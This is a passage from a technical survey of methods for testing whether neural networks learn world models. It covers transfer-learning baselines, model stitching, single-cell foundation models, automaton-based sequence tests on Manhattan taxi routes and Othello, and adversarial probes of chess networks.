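Fine-tuning beat training from scratch in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but sometimes by very little. The best network identified car models with 93.3% accuracy after pretraining on ImageNet and 92.7% without it. For aircraft, the figures were 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has 12,455 photographs of cars, more than the 8,144 in the car dataset's training set, but it sorts them into only 10 classes, such as sports cars, while the car dataset has 196. Features learned from these broad classes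 apparently did little to help the network tell one make and year from another.

Pretraining still saved time. Across the datasets, fine-tuning took an average of 1,151 steps to approach its best performance, while training from scratch took 19,531, about 17 times as many.

### Other baselines and choices of task

Training the same architecture from scratch can be a poor baseline if the network is too large for the task. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) examined the common practice of fine-tuning ImageNet networks on medical images. One task was to detect diabetic eye disease in photographs of the retina. They compared ResNet-50 with much simpler networks of four or five layers, scoring each by AUC, where 50 is chance and 100 is perfect.

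| Network | Parameters (millions) | Full data, scratch | Full data, pretrained | 5,000 images, scratch | 5,000 images, pretrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 23.6 | 96.4 | 96.7 | 92.2 | 94.6 |
| CBR-LargeT | 8.5 | 96.2 | 96.2 | 93.6 | 93.9 |
| CBR-LargeW | 8.4 | 95.8 | 95.8 | 93.6 | 93.7 |
| CBR-Tiny | 1.1 | 95.8 | 95.8 | – | – |

Pretraining made little difference with around 250,000 training images. With 5,000, it seemed to add 2.4 points to ResNet-50's score, but switching to a smaller network added 1.4 points without any pretraining. Testing only ResNet-50 would therefore have made the whole gain look like an effect of transfer.

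Pretraining had mixed results on chest X-rays. For the smallest network, it raised the score for fluid in the lungs from 84.9 to 89.8 but slightly lowered the scores for two other conditions. *Transfer or Self-Supervised?* (2024) still describes the benefits of ImageNet pretraining for medical images as inconsistent, particularly for greyscale images.

The choice of target data matters as much as the choice of baseline. If the new task's images or texts were in the pretraining data, the network may have memorised details of them, and this is difficult to check when the pretraining data are a large collection from the web. Success on one task is also weak evidence of generality, so a broad claim needs several tasks that differ from each other and from the original one. ImageNet's categories include most of the cat and dog breeds in one of Kornblith and colleagues' datasets, so success on that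 dataset shows less about transfer than success on tasks whose labels have no counterpart in pretraining.

### Gains that do not come from features

A fair comparison with training from scratch can show that pretrained weights help, but not whether their features are the reason. The scale of the weights alone may have made training easier. Raghu and colleagues tested this by drawing new random weights for each layer, with the same mean and variance as that layer's pretrained weights. This keeps the scale of the weights but destroys the features.

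The rescaled networks learned much faster than networks with ordinary random weights. With 10,000 retinal images, ResNet-50 scored 93.3 when it started from ordinary random weights, 94.4 from rescaled random weights and 94.8 from pretrained weights. Most of the improvement therefore came from the scale of the weights, though the differences are small.

Raghu and colleagues also copied only some of the pretrained layers. The first layer alone produced the largest gain in training speed. But they got the same benefit by filling that layer with Gabor filters, which are striped patterns that respond to edges and can be defined without training a network.

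In *What is being transferred in transfer learning?*, Neyshabur, Sedghi and Zhang (2020) scrambled images to separate the gains from reusing features from the other gains of pretraining. They cut the images of a new task into equal blocks, shuffled the blocks, and compared a network that started from ImageNet weights with one that started from random weights. Large blocks preserve parts of objects. When each block is a single pixel, only the overall distribution of pixel values remains, so features that detect shape or texture cannot help.

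For photographs and clip art, the pretrained network's relative advantage in accuracy shrank as the blocks became smaller, as expected if it had been reusing visual features. For quick hand drawings, the advantage did not shrink in this way, so something else must have produced much of it. The pretrained network's learning speed also stayed fairly stable as the blocks shrank, while the other network's speed dropped sharply.

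Neyshabur and colleagues attribute the remaining gains to low-level statistics of the images. Their experiment supports the claim that the gains can occur without visual features, but it does not separate the effect of low-level statistics from the effect of the weights' scale, because the pretrained network had both advantages.

They also looked for signs of reuse inside the networks. On chest X-rays, the activations of two networks fine-tuned from the same pretrained weights had a similarity of 0.82 out of 1 in an early stage, compared with 0.01 for two networks trained from scratch. Mixing the weights of two fine-tuned networks gave a network that worked about as well as either, but mixing two trained from scratch did not. Fine-tuned networks clearly stay near their starting point, but this is weaker evidence of useful features than it seems, because Raghu and colleagues found that the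 early layers of large networks change little even when training starts from random weights.

### Stitching two networks together

Model stitching tests more directly whether features can be reused, because it keeps them fixed. Lenc and Vedaldi proposed it in 2015, and Bansal, Nakkiran and Barak (2021), in *Revisiting Model Stitching to Compare Neural Representations*, developed it further. The researcher joins the early layers of network B to the late layers of network A:

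1. Freeze both networks.
2. Insert one simple layer s between B's early layers and A's late layers. For images, this is usually a linear function applied separately at each position.
3. Train only s, so that the combined network does A's task as well as possible.
4. Subtract A's own test loss from that of the combined network.

The difference is the stitching penalty:

penalty = min over s of L(A_late ∘ s ∘ B_early) − L(A),

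where L is the loss and ∘ means that the output of the function on the right becomes the input of the one on its left. If the penalty is zero or negative, B's early layers are at least as useful to A as its own. The extra layer is necessary because two networks can compute the same features in a different order.

As a control, Bansal and colleagues used an untrained network as B. The penalty was high, especially at later layers, which showed that the inserted layer could not learn the task by itself. Fine-tuning the whole combination is a less reliable test because trained and untrained versions of B can give similar results.

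Most of the experiments used CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten categories. Networks of the same design that started from different random weights could exchange layers with at most about three points of extra error. On ImageNet, early layers trained without labels could replace layers trained with them, with up to about five points of extra error. Early layers from a network trained on 25,000 images improved a network trained on 10,000.

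The experiment that came closest to testing transfer used a network trained only to tell animals from objects. The first half of its layers could replace the first half of a network trained on all ten categories, with little loss in performance. The features in those layers were therefore useful for distinctions the network had not been trained to make.

A stitched network may still succeed for the wrong reason. In *Model Stitching*, Hernandez, Dangovski and colleagues (2023) found that small networks could work well even when the activations came from a much later layer than the one they replaced. Activations from that stage may already nearly determine the category, so they should look nothing like the edges and textures that early layers usually provide. Hernandez and colleagues suspect that the inserted layer produces other activations that happen to lead to the right answers. The control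 with an untrained network doesn't rule this out, because an untrained network has not separated the categories.

### Large pretrained models of cells

Biologists have recently had to make the same comparisons for models of single cells. Sequencing can measure the activity of thousands of genes in each of many cells. Several groups have pretrained large networks, which they call foundation models, on tens of millions of these measurements, hoping to get representations that work for many tasks. Geneformer and scGPT are two of the best known.

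*Zero-shot evaluation reveals limitations of single-cell foundation models* (Kedzierska, Crawford and colleagues, 2025) tested the models' representations without further training. This matters for discovery because a biologist looking for an unknown type of cell has no labels for fine-tuning a model. *Machine learning predictions surpass individual mRNAs* similarly reports that scTranslator, a model that predicts protein levels, did poorly unless researchers fine-tuned it on cells from the same experiment. Older methods also work if they have such cells.

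Another use is to predict how the activity of all genes will change when an experimenter alters one or two of them. *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines* (Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders, 2025) compared five foundation models and two other deep-learning models with deliberately simple baselines, and none of the seven did better.

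*Systema* builds such a baseline from simple averages. For an alteration of one unseen gene, the baseline predicts the average activity of all the altered cells in the training data. For genes X and Y together, it averages the typical results of altering X alone and Y alone. If some gene's activity is 4 after the first alteration and 6 after the second, the prediction for the combined alteration is 5. If the training data doesn't include altering X or Y alone, the overall average replaces the missing result. On data from ten experiments, these averages did about as well as three established methods, including scGPT, even though they contain no model of how genes interact. If most alterations disturb cells in similar ways, a network can also score well by learning only the shared disturbance.

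*Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* (Wong, Hill and Moccia, 2025) likewise found that a simple baseline beat the best deep-learning methods. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites many benchmarks with this result, but also newer ones that use different measures and in which foundation models do better. It leaves the question open and recommends choosing measures that suit the intended use.

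The models do better on some other tasks. *Evaluating the Utilities of Foundation Models in Single‐Cell Data Analysis* ranked ten of them on eight tasks. Geneformer predicted gene functions better than classical models did, and pretraining improved its results. But foundation models did not beat specialised methods at removing technical differences between experiments. So some of these representations transfer, though not to every task their developers intended.

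Of these tasks, predicting the effect of altering a gene comes closest to testing for a world model in the stronger sense, because the network must predict what an action will change. A network can learn from millions of cells which genes tend to be active together without learning which of them control the others. The results on gene alterations are what one would expect from such a network, although noisy data or poor fine-tuning could also produce them.

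### Why transfer alone does not show a world model

Many useful features carry little information about the state of the world. The Gabor filters in Raghu and colleagues' experiment helped a network learn to diagnose eye disease, but they only detect edges. Static word vectors, which capture word associations, also help with many language tasks.

A shortcut can transfer too. The network that relied on rulers to identify skin cancer would probably do well on photographs from a second hospital if doctors there also placed rulers beside suspicious lesions. Testing it on photographs from several such hospitals would make the evidence look stronger, but still wouldn't show whether the network can identify cancer without the rulers.

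A representation can help with many tasks without encoding a map. If it encoded only each town's country, it would help a classifier predict the town's language, currency and climate, but not which of two towns in the same country is farther north. Success on that last task is therefore better evidence of a map than success on the other three combined.

A network may also fail to transfer even if it has learned a world model. For example, it could represent the Othello board accurately and still learn slowly on a 10×10 board, because the new squares need new input tokens and its rules for captures may apply only to particular squares. The most informative new tasks share the old task's proposed world state but not its shortcuts. Even then, the result depends on the network's inductive bias, which is its tendency to choose some functions over others that also fit the new data.

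## Testing world models through the sequences a network accepts

If researchers know the exact rules of the world behind the data, they can use a network's predictions alone to check whether it accepts the same sequences of moves as the world allows. Probes and interventions, by contrast, require access to the network's activations, and most transfer tests require further training. In tests based on predictions alone, "world model" means the states and moves implied by the predictions, however the network produces them.

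### A world with five positions

The worlds in these tests are usually deterministic finite automata (DFAs). A DFA has a finite set of states Q, an alphabet Σ of possible moves, a start state q₀, a set F of accepting states, and a transition function δ that gives the next state for each state and move. Here, every state is accepting except a reject state, which the automaton enters after an illegal move and never leaves. A sequence of moves is legal if it avoids the reject state.

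A simple example is a counter on a line of five positions, numbered 1 to 5 from left to right. It starts at position 3, and each move takes it one step left (L) or right (R). Moving off either end is illegal, so only R is legal at position 1 and only L at position 5. Both moves are legal at positions 2, 3 and 4.

Someone who looks only at the legal next moves therefore cannot tell position 2 from position 3. Telling them apart takes a sequence of at least two moves. LL works because it takes the counter from 3 to 1, but runs it off the end if it starts at 2.

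The Myhill-Nerode theorem, a result from the 1950s about formal languages, generalises this. Two sequences are equivalent if exactly the same continuations are legal after both. LR and RL are equivalent because both return the counter to position 3. By the theorem, a finite automaton can describe a set of legal sequences if and only if all possible sequences fall into finitely many equivalence classes, and the smallest such automaton has one state for each class. For any two states of that automaton, some continuation is legal from one and illegal from the other. A network that has recovered the five positions must therefore allow the same continuations after LR as after RL, and a different set after L.

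### Why legal next moves are not enough

*Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) turned this theorem into a set of tests. In these tests, a network accepts a token if it gives the token a probability above a small threshold ε, and accepts a sequence if it accepts each token in turn. The network recovers the world if, after every legal sequence, it accepts every legal continuation and no others.

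Perfect next-token prediction is equivalent to recovery. A continuation is legal when each token is legal given everything before it, so a network that accepts exactly the legal next tokens after every legal sequence also accepts exactly the legal continuations. The converse holds because a single token is itself a continuation.

A network can predict the next token almost perfectly without tracking the state. Vafa and colleagues show this with a game they call cumulative Connect-4. Players drop discs into seven columns until the whole board is full, and a move is illegal only if its column is full. Suppose the board has 1,000 rows and a model gives each column a probability of 1/7, regardless of earlier moves. Each column can hold anywhere from 0 to 1,000 discs, so it is full in one of 1,001 cases, and the share of states with no full column is (1,000/1,001)⁷, or about 99.3%. The model's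 predictions are exactly right in all of those states.

Longer sequences would reveal this model's flaws only if they distinguished between boards. For one pair of boards in the paper, the shortest sequence that is legal from one but not the other has four moves, yet about 8.8 × 10²⁷ sequences of 29 moves are legal from both.

The common next-token test is weaker still, because it checks only whether the network's top prediction is legal. On the line of five positions, a network could pass without tracking the counter's position by always predicting the reverse of the last move, which is always legal.

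### Compression and distinction

Vafa and colleagues focus on the sequences that distinguish one state from another. The Myhill-Nerode boundary B(q₁, q₂) is the set of continuations that are legal from state q₁ but become illegal from state q₂ only at their last token. The boundary between positions 3 and 2 contains LL, LRLL, RLLL and infinitely many others, since the counter can move back and forth any number of times before the move that is illegal from position 2.

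Now take a sequence s₁ that leads to q₁ and a sequence s₂ that leads to q₂. The network has its own boundary, Bₘ(s₁, s₂), which consists of the continuations that it accepts after s₁ and stops accepting after s₂ only at the last token. Let D(q₁, q₂) be all the continuations that are legal from q₁ but not from q₂, and Dₘ(s₁, s₂) all those the network accepts after s₁ but not after s₂. Then

boundary recall = |B(q₁, q₂) ∩ Dₘ(s₁, s₂)| / |B(q₁, q₂)|,

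boundary precision = |Bₘ(s₁, s₂) ∩ D(q₁, q₂)| / |Bₘ(s₁, s₂)|.

For each pair of different states, recall is the share of real differences that also appear in the network's predictions, and precision is the share of predicted differences that are real. Distinction recall and distinction precision are the averages of these values over such pairs.

Compression precision uses two sequences that lead to the same state. The same continuations are valid after both, so the network's boundary for the pair should be empty. The network scores 1 if it is empty, and 0 if it accepts even one continuation after the first sequence but not after the second.

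A network needs to do well on both compression and distinction tests. One that accepted L and R everywhere would have perfect compression, because it would treat all sequences alike, but its distinction recall would be 0. Training for compression can also make distinction worse. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (2026) reports that bringing together sequences with a shared future slightly lowered distinction precision.

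Boundaries are usually far too large to compute in full, so Vafa and colleagues sampled them. To test compression, they generated 30 continuations of the first sequence in which every token had a probability above ε = 0.01, then checked whether every token also exceeded ε when the same continuation followed the second sequence. More samples can only reveal more failures, so the reported score is an upper limit.

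### The streets of Manhattan

Their main experiment used taxi rides in Manhattan, on a map with 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. Each training sequence gives the origin and destination, then a list of compass directions such as N or SW, and finally an end token. The state consists of the current intersection and the destination.

The researchers generated three datasets of routes. The first has 2.9 million shortest paths, and the second has 31 million "noisy" shortest paths, for which they randomly lengthened streets to imitate traffic. Both use pickup and dropoff points from real rides. The third has 91 million random walks with randomly chosen endpoints. The researchers trained a transformer with 89 million parameters on the shortest paths and transformers with 1.5 billion parameters on the other two datasets.

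For origin-destination pairs that were not in the training data, 96% to 99% of the networks' routes were valid, and the shortest-paths model found the true shortest path 97% of the time. The networks also passed the usual tests, shown in the first two columns below. The state probe is a linear probe for the current intersection.

| Training data | Next-token test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
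|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained) | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random-walks model distinguishes different states almost perfectly but fails half of the compression tests, which check whether a model accepts the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. When Vafa and colleagues compared only the next tokens after the two sequences, the model's compression precision was 100%, so its errors appear only in longer continuations.

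The researchers also drew the map implied by each model's routes. Their algorithm keeps the real intersections and adds a real street whenever a route uses one. When a route contains an illegal move, the algorithm adds a false street, choosing the one that allows the most subsequent moves. From 6,400 routes by the random-walks model, it produced a tangle of streets that pointed in impossible directions and crossed over others. As a control, the researchers added random errors to routes from the true map at the model's error rate. The resulting map was much closer to the real one, so random errors alone don't explain the model's map.

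Finally, they tested the models on detours. With a fixed probability at each step, they replaced the model's move with another legal one, always leaving a way to reach the destination in time. For random detours, they picked the legal move at random, and for adversarial detours, they picked the one to which the model assigned the lowest probability. The table shows the percentage of valid routes.

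| Training data | Detours | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | Random | 99 | 69 | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Shortest paths | Adversarial | 99 | 66 | 6 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Random | 96 | 52 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| Noisy shortest paths | Adversarial | 96 | 64 | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Random walks | Random | 99 | 99 | 100 | 97 | 74 |
| Random walks | Adversarial | 99 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 51 |

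Routes in the shortest-paths data average about 39 moves, so at a detour rate of 1%, about a third of rides should include a detour. About a third of all rides failed, which suggests that a single detour was usually enough to make a route fail.

The detours are the best evidence against the two shortest-paths models, because the models' low distinction scores could have another cause. A model that predicted shortest paths perfectly would give almost all of its probability to one move at each intersection. It would reject most legal moves because they never appear in its data, so it would score badly on recall even if it had the whole map. On a detour, however, the model only has to produce some legal route.

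### How much depends on the threshold

The random-walks model's compression score depends heavily on ε. Vafa and colleagues varied the threshold on a smaller sample, with these results for that model:

| Threshold ε | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.16 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.01 | 0.46 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 0.0001 | 0.79 | 1.00 | 0.97 |
| 0.000001 | 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.11 |

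They conclude that the model is incoherent at every threshold, which is true if coherence requires perfect scores on all three measures. But the model comes fairly close at 0.0001, and the theory gives no reason to prefer 0.01. A move with a probability of 0.011 after one sequence and 0.009 after the other counts as a failure at 0.01, although the two predictions are nearly the same. For the shortest-paths model, distinction precision and recall stay below 0.4 at all four thresholds, so the conclusion about that model depends less on the choice of threshold.

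Compression precision is also a strict measure. If each of the 30 continuations has 50 moves, the network has to pass 1,500 checks to score 1 for the pair. A network with an independent 1-in-1,500 chance of failing each check would fail about 63% of the pairs. A score of 0.50 therefore doesn't necessarily mean that the network confuses half of its states.

Too little training was also part of the problem. In *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models*, Teoh, Tomar and colleagues (2025) trained on the random walks for six passes instead of one, because performance was still improving after the first. An ordinary transformer trained this way reached a compression score of 0.65, and 85% of its routes were valid with random detours at 75% of steps.

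They also tested NextLat, a method that trains the network to predict its own next final-layer activations from the current ones and the next token. Transformers can look back at every earlier token, so ordinary training does little to encourage them to summarise the past in one place. NextLat encourages this, and it raised the compression score to 0.71 and the share of detour rides handled to 95%. Compression and robustness, however, did not always go together. A model trained with joint multi-token prediction had a compression score of only 0.32 but handled 87% of the detour rides, slightly more than the ordinary transformer.

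### Othello and seating puzzles

Vafa and colleagues applied the same tests to two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on random legal games.

| Training data | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall | Valid games, 10% random detours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 | 5% |
| Random games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 97% |

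Researchers could edit the board encoded in the network trained on random games, and that network behaves almost exactly like the true game. If its internal rules are as messy and local as the student researchers found, a messy mechanism can produce nearly coherent behaviour. These tests cannot distinguish such a mechanism from a clean algorithm.

Vafa and colleagues tested language models with puzzles in which three people sit in three seats. Statements such as "Person A is sitting in seat 1" narrow down the possible arrangements, and the state is the set of arrangements that remain. They could not read token probabilities from some of the models, so they asked each model whether a further statement was possible. To test compression, they gave each model two sets of statements that left the same arrangements open, and checked whether it judged five further statements the same way after both.

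The eight models solved 77% to 100% of puzzles in which the statements fixed the whole arrangement. But their compression precision ranged from 0.08 to 0.53, and their distinction recall from 0.18 to 0.57. GPT-4 solved all of these puzzles but scored only 0.21 on compression precision and 0.56 on distinction recall. The paper's text reports compression precision of 0.40 or below for every model, but its table lists 0.53 for Qwen 1.5 with 110 billion parameters.

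Occasional errors lower the compression score sharply here too. Suppose a model judges each statement correctly 90% of the time, with independent errors. Its two judgements of the same statement agree 82% of the time, so all five pairs agree only 37% of the time. Under the same assumption, a model that is right about 84% of the time would get GPT-4's score of 0.21. That accuracy is poor for a puzzle with three people, but it looks more like unreliable reasoning than the absence of any model of the seats.

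All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, so their scores are weak evidence about current systems. *From Word to World* (2025) tested newer models on a different task, predicting the next state of text-based environments. In one of these environments, SciWorld, Claude Sonnet 4.5 was right 57% of the time without examples and 73% with three. These figures measure single-step predictions and do not show whether a model treats two routes to the same state as equivalent.

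### Provoking illegal chess moves

Balogh and Jelasity (2026), in *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, avoid the threshold by looking only at the move a network picks. They call a network sound if it picks a legal move after every legal sequence that has one. A sound network may ignore many legal moves, so soundness is a weaker requirement than recovery. Still, results on learning languages from examples suggest that soundness is the most one can hope for. A single counterexample disproves soundness, and Balogh and Jelasity try to find counterexamples efficiently.

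The researchers trained 24 chess networks, combining six datasets with four training methods. Three datasets contained random legal games. The other three contained high-quality games from the Millionbase collection, games by the chess program Stockfish against other programs, and human games from the website Lichess. The networks learned to predict either the next token of the game or the whole set of legal next tokens. For each objective, the researchers trained one version alone and another together with a linear probe for the board.

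On ordinary games, between 94.65% and 99.98% of the networks' moves were legal. Balogh and Jelasity then had each network play Black in 1,000 games, starting from ten-move openings in its training data. White always made legal moves, which the researchers chose in one of five ways:

- **Random:** any legal move.
- **Most likely:** the legal move to which the network gives the highest probability.
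- **Least likely:** the legal move to which it gives the lowest, as in Vafa and colleagues' adversarial detours.
- **Misleading the probe:** the move after which a linear probe is most wrong about the board.
- **Provoking an error:** the move after which the network gives the highest probability to some illegal reply.

An attack succeeded if the network ever made an illegal move or wrongly ended the game. The table gives the success rates for four networks, in per cent. The last three figures for Lichess are approximate because they come from the increases the paper reports for unfamiliar openings.

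| Training data and target | Legal moves in ordinary games | Random | Most likely | Least likely | Misleading the probe | Provoking an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500,000 random games, next token | 96.34 | 95 | 42 | 95 | 89 | 99.6 |
| 10 million random games, next token | 99.86 | 67 | 17 | 52 | 54 | 97 |
| 10 million random games, all legal tokens | 99.85 | 87 | 90 | 90 | 81 | 99 |
| 16 million Lichess games, next token | 99.85 | 11 | 29 | 7 | 6 | 39 |

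None of the 24 networks was sound. The most effective attack by far was looking one move ahead for an illegal reply. Playing the least likely moves was often no better than playing random ones, and a researcher who had tried only those moves would have greatly overestimated how sound the Lichess network was.

The gap between the legal-move rate and the success rates is smaller than it seems. If a network makes illegal moves 0.14% of the time, it would make at least one in about 7% of games in which it plays 50 moves, even when no one is trying to cause an error.

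Some of the successes also have little to do with chess. No training game was longer than 150 moves, and many networks, especially those trained on all legal tokens, became extremely unreliable as soon as a game passed that length. Random play beat the third network in the table in 87% of games, but the paper attributes only 6 percentage points each to illegal moves and false endings. Unreliability after move 150 probably explains most of the rest. When Balogh and Jelasity provoked errors in the second network, false endings accounted for about half of the successes. False endings do violate the rules, but they don't show that the network has lost track of the pieces.

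The Lichess network had seemed the soundest, so Balogh and Jelasity tested it again after random legal openings that were not in its training data. Attempts to provoke an error succeeded in 67% of games after 20 random moves, 79% after 40 and 86% after 60, compared with 39% without the random openings. The success rate of random play rose from 11% to 50%. The network had seemed sound largely because it kept games in familiar positions, where it gives high probability to only a few good moves.

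### Do the chess networks use the board?

The attack on the probe was meant to test whether the networks rely on the board state that a probe can read from them. It made the probe much less accurate but often provoked fewer illegal moves than random play did. Training a network together with a probe brought the probe's accuracy close to 100% on the larger datasets but hardly made the network's moves more reliable.

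For a more direct comparison, Balogh and Jelasity computed two gradients with respect to the last layer's activations. One gives the change in activations that would improve the probe's answer most quickly, and the other does the same for the predicted move. In every network, the cosine distance between the two gradients was from 0.966 to 1.000, where 1 means they are at right angles. A small change that corrects the probe's board would therefore barely affect the predicted move.

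They also counted how many of the illegal moves provoked by the attack on the probe would have been legal on the board that the probe reported. The paper's caption describes the resulting ratio as the share of illegal moves that are legal on the probe's board, but the text describes it as the share that are illegal there too. The caption must be right, because the ratio is 2.3% for the Lichess network trained with a probe, and illegal moves should usually also be illegal on the board reported by a probe that is nearly always correct. Only this reading supports the paper's conclusion that the networks usually err even though the probe has the relevant part of the board right.

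Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the extracted boards have no causal role in most of their networks. Their evidence supports this only for the last layer, where they placed all their probes. By that point a network needs only the scores for its next token, and it may have used the board in earlier layers. The Othello edits worked because researchers made them in the middle layers. The chess study did not include comparable edits, so it leaves open whether the networks use a board.

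### What a failure refutes

A single illegal move shows that a network is not sound, and a single bad continuation shows that it has not recovered the world exactly. But the network may still have an accurate world model that it uses imperfectly. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's definition of a world model, for example, allows approximate matches. Researchers have to look inside a network to find out why it failed.

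Beckmann, Queloz and Freitas (2026), in *World Modeling in Transformers*, did this for the random-walks model from the taxi study. Averages of the model's activations at layer 18 identified the current intersection 99.7% of the time. To test whether the model uses this information, they took rides one move from the destination and edited the activations to encode a different intersection, also one move away. In 93% of 200 cases, the model chose the move that would have been right from the new intersection, compared with 8% when they used random intersections and 0% without an edit. The model also encodes streets. Given the activations and a move, linear probes found the correct next intersection 89% of the time for intersections absent from the probes' training data.

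The bad routes seem to have a different cause. The directions that encode the 4,516 intersections overlap because they lie mostly in a space of only 244 dimensions. When the signal for the current intersection is weak, the signal for another can be stronger, and the model may then choose a move that is legal only at that other intersection. The signal is weakest late in a ride that is still far from its destination. Such states make up 0.1% of the training data but 5.4% of the test for reconstructing the map.

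Beckmann and colleagues examined 146 pairs of sequences that led to the same state, 94 of which failed the compression test. In all 146 pairs, the activations after both sequences encoded the same, correct intersection. When the researchers moved the destination farther away without changing the sequences, the compression score fell from 0.98 to 0.17, but the encoded intersections remained correct in 99.8% of cases. The compression failures therefore arose mostly during the long continuations, not because the model had confused the starting points.

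Strengthening the signal for the correct intersection after every move raised the compression score from 0.52 to 0.69 and the share of test rides without an illegal move from 91.5% to 97.3%. This supports the explanation, but about two-thirds of the compression failures remained. Because the edit gives the model the right answer, it shows that the model can use a good position signal but doesn't show whether it can produce one reliably.

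The shortest-paths model, by contrast, probably does lack a good map, as its behaviour suggested. Vafa and colleagues' probe found the right intersection in 91% of examples, but Beckmann and colleagues could decode only 12.7% of intersections with at least 90% accuracy. Counting intersections instead of examples keeps a few frequently visited intersections from dominating the result. Probes for the next intersection succeeded 23.5% of the time. The sequence tests ranked the models correctly but could not show that the random-walks and shortest-paths models fail for different reasons.

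All of these tests also require a world whose rules are known. Vafa and colleagues need the rules written as a finite automaton, while Balogh and Jelasity need only a way to list the legal continuations of any sequence. Both are available for board games and street maps. Nobody can list the valid continuations of an ordinary English paragraph, so researchers can test language models this way only on small artificial domains, such as the seating puzzles. A result there may not hold for the rest of what the model has learned.

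## Testing world models through how a network learns new tasks

Tests based on accepted sequences only cover the task a network learned in pretraining. A world model should also help with other questions about the same world. Someone who can follow an Othello game can also say which player has more discs, even if they have never been asked. *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (Vafa, Chang and colleagues, 2025) introduces a test based on this idea, called the inductive bias probe. Researchers fine-tune the network on a few examples of a new task and examine its predictions for other inputs, whereas the probes that read properties from activations leave the network frozen.

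With so few examples, the predictions depend heavily on the network's inductive bias, the kinds of function it favours. According to the no-free-lunch theorem, no learner does better than another on average over all possible functions, so each does better only on some of them. Vafa and colleagues reason that a network with a world model should favour functions of the world's state. Their test therefore measures whether the network's predictions depend on the state, not whether they are correct.

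### Same state, different state

Suppose that the world has a finite number of states and that φ(x) is the state that input x leads to. The procedure has four steps:

1. Give each state a random label, 0 or 1, so that inputs leading to the same state share a label.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the network on 100 labelled inputs.
3. Record its predictions for other inputs.
4. Repeat with new random labels until there are 100 fine-tuned copies.

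If m(x) is a copy's prediction for x, the two scores are

R-IB = P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) = φ(x′)),

D-IB = 1 − P(m(x) = m(x′), given that φ(x) ≠ φ(x′)),

where the probabilities are averages over pairs of inputs and over copies. R-IB measures whether the network respects the state by making the same prediction for the same state. D-IB measures whether it distinguishes between states.

For example, in the five-position counter, which starts at position 3, the sequences LR and RL lead to position 3, and L and LRL lead to position 2. If the researcher labels only LR and L, and the network goes by the last move instead of the position, it makes the same prediction for RL, L and LRL because they all end in L. The table shows its predictions for each possible labelling.

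| Label of position 3 | Label of position 2 | LR | RL | L | LRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The network always gets both labelled examples right. But its predictions for LR and RL agree in only two of the four cases, while those for L and LRL always agree, so R-IB is 0.75. Predictions for pairs from different positions agree 75% of the time, so D-IB is 0.25.

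A network that used the position would have an R-IB of 1 and a D-IB of 0.5, because two random labels match half the time. Vafa and colleagues rescale the scores so that 1 is perfect. One sentence in their appendix reverses the scale, but the results make sense only if higher is better. With a linear rescaling, the network in the example would score 0.5 on both measures.

As with compression and distinction, neither score means much alone. After rescaling, a model that always predicts 0 gets a perfect R-IB but a D-IB of 0, and a model that guesses at random gets the reverse.

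### The general version

In a solar system, the state varies continuously and two inputs almost never share it exactly. Vafa and colleagues therefore measure how well the prediction for one input can be used to guess the prediction for another:

I(x, x′) = − min over h of E[ℓ(h(m(x)), m(x′))].

E is the average over fine-tuned copies, ℓ is a loss, and h is any function from a chosen class. For the solar systems, h leaves the prediction unchanged and ℓ is the squared difference, so I is close to its maximum of 0 when the copies produce similar outputs for the two inputs.

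The researcher computes the same quantity for an oracle, a learner that receives the true state and fits a simple function of it to the same examples. The researcher then groups pairs of inputs by the oracle's value and averages the network's values in each group. If the network extrapolates as the oracle does, a plot of these averages against the oracle's values follows the diagonal.

### Planets without gravity

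Kepler found that planets move in ellipses, and Newton later explained the ellipses with laws that also apply to many other problems. Vafa and colleagues wanted to know whether a network trained only to predict orbits would learn Newton's mechanics.

The researchers simulated 10 million solar systems with one to ten planets each and recorded the positions of the planets and the star at intervals of a week or six months. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins, so that a position became a pair of tokens, and trained a transformer with 109 million parameters to predict the next position. Its predictions for new systems had an R² above 0.9999. A high R² is easy to reach here because planets often move little between observations. The paper's error figures imply that repeating the last position would already give an R² above 0.998. But one step ahead, the network's squared error was about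 6,000 times smaller than this baseline's, and 100 steps ahead it was about 1,000 times smaller.

For the inductive bias probe, the state consisted of the relative position, the relative velocity and the masses. The researchers made 100 datasets of 100 examples, with each label a linear function of the state. The fine-tuned networks often gave similar outputs for very different states and different outputs for similar ones. Networks pretrained on pairs of bodies with similar masses also did poorly, even when the fine-tuning data included two labelled points from every test orbit.

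They then fine-tuned the network to predict the force on a planet, which Newton's law gives as

F = G · m₁m₂ / r²,

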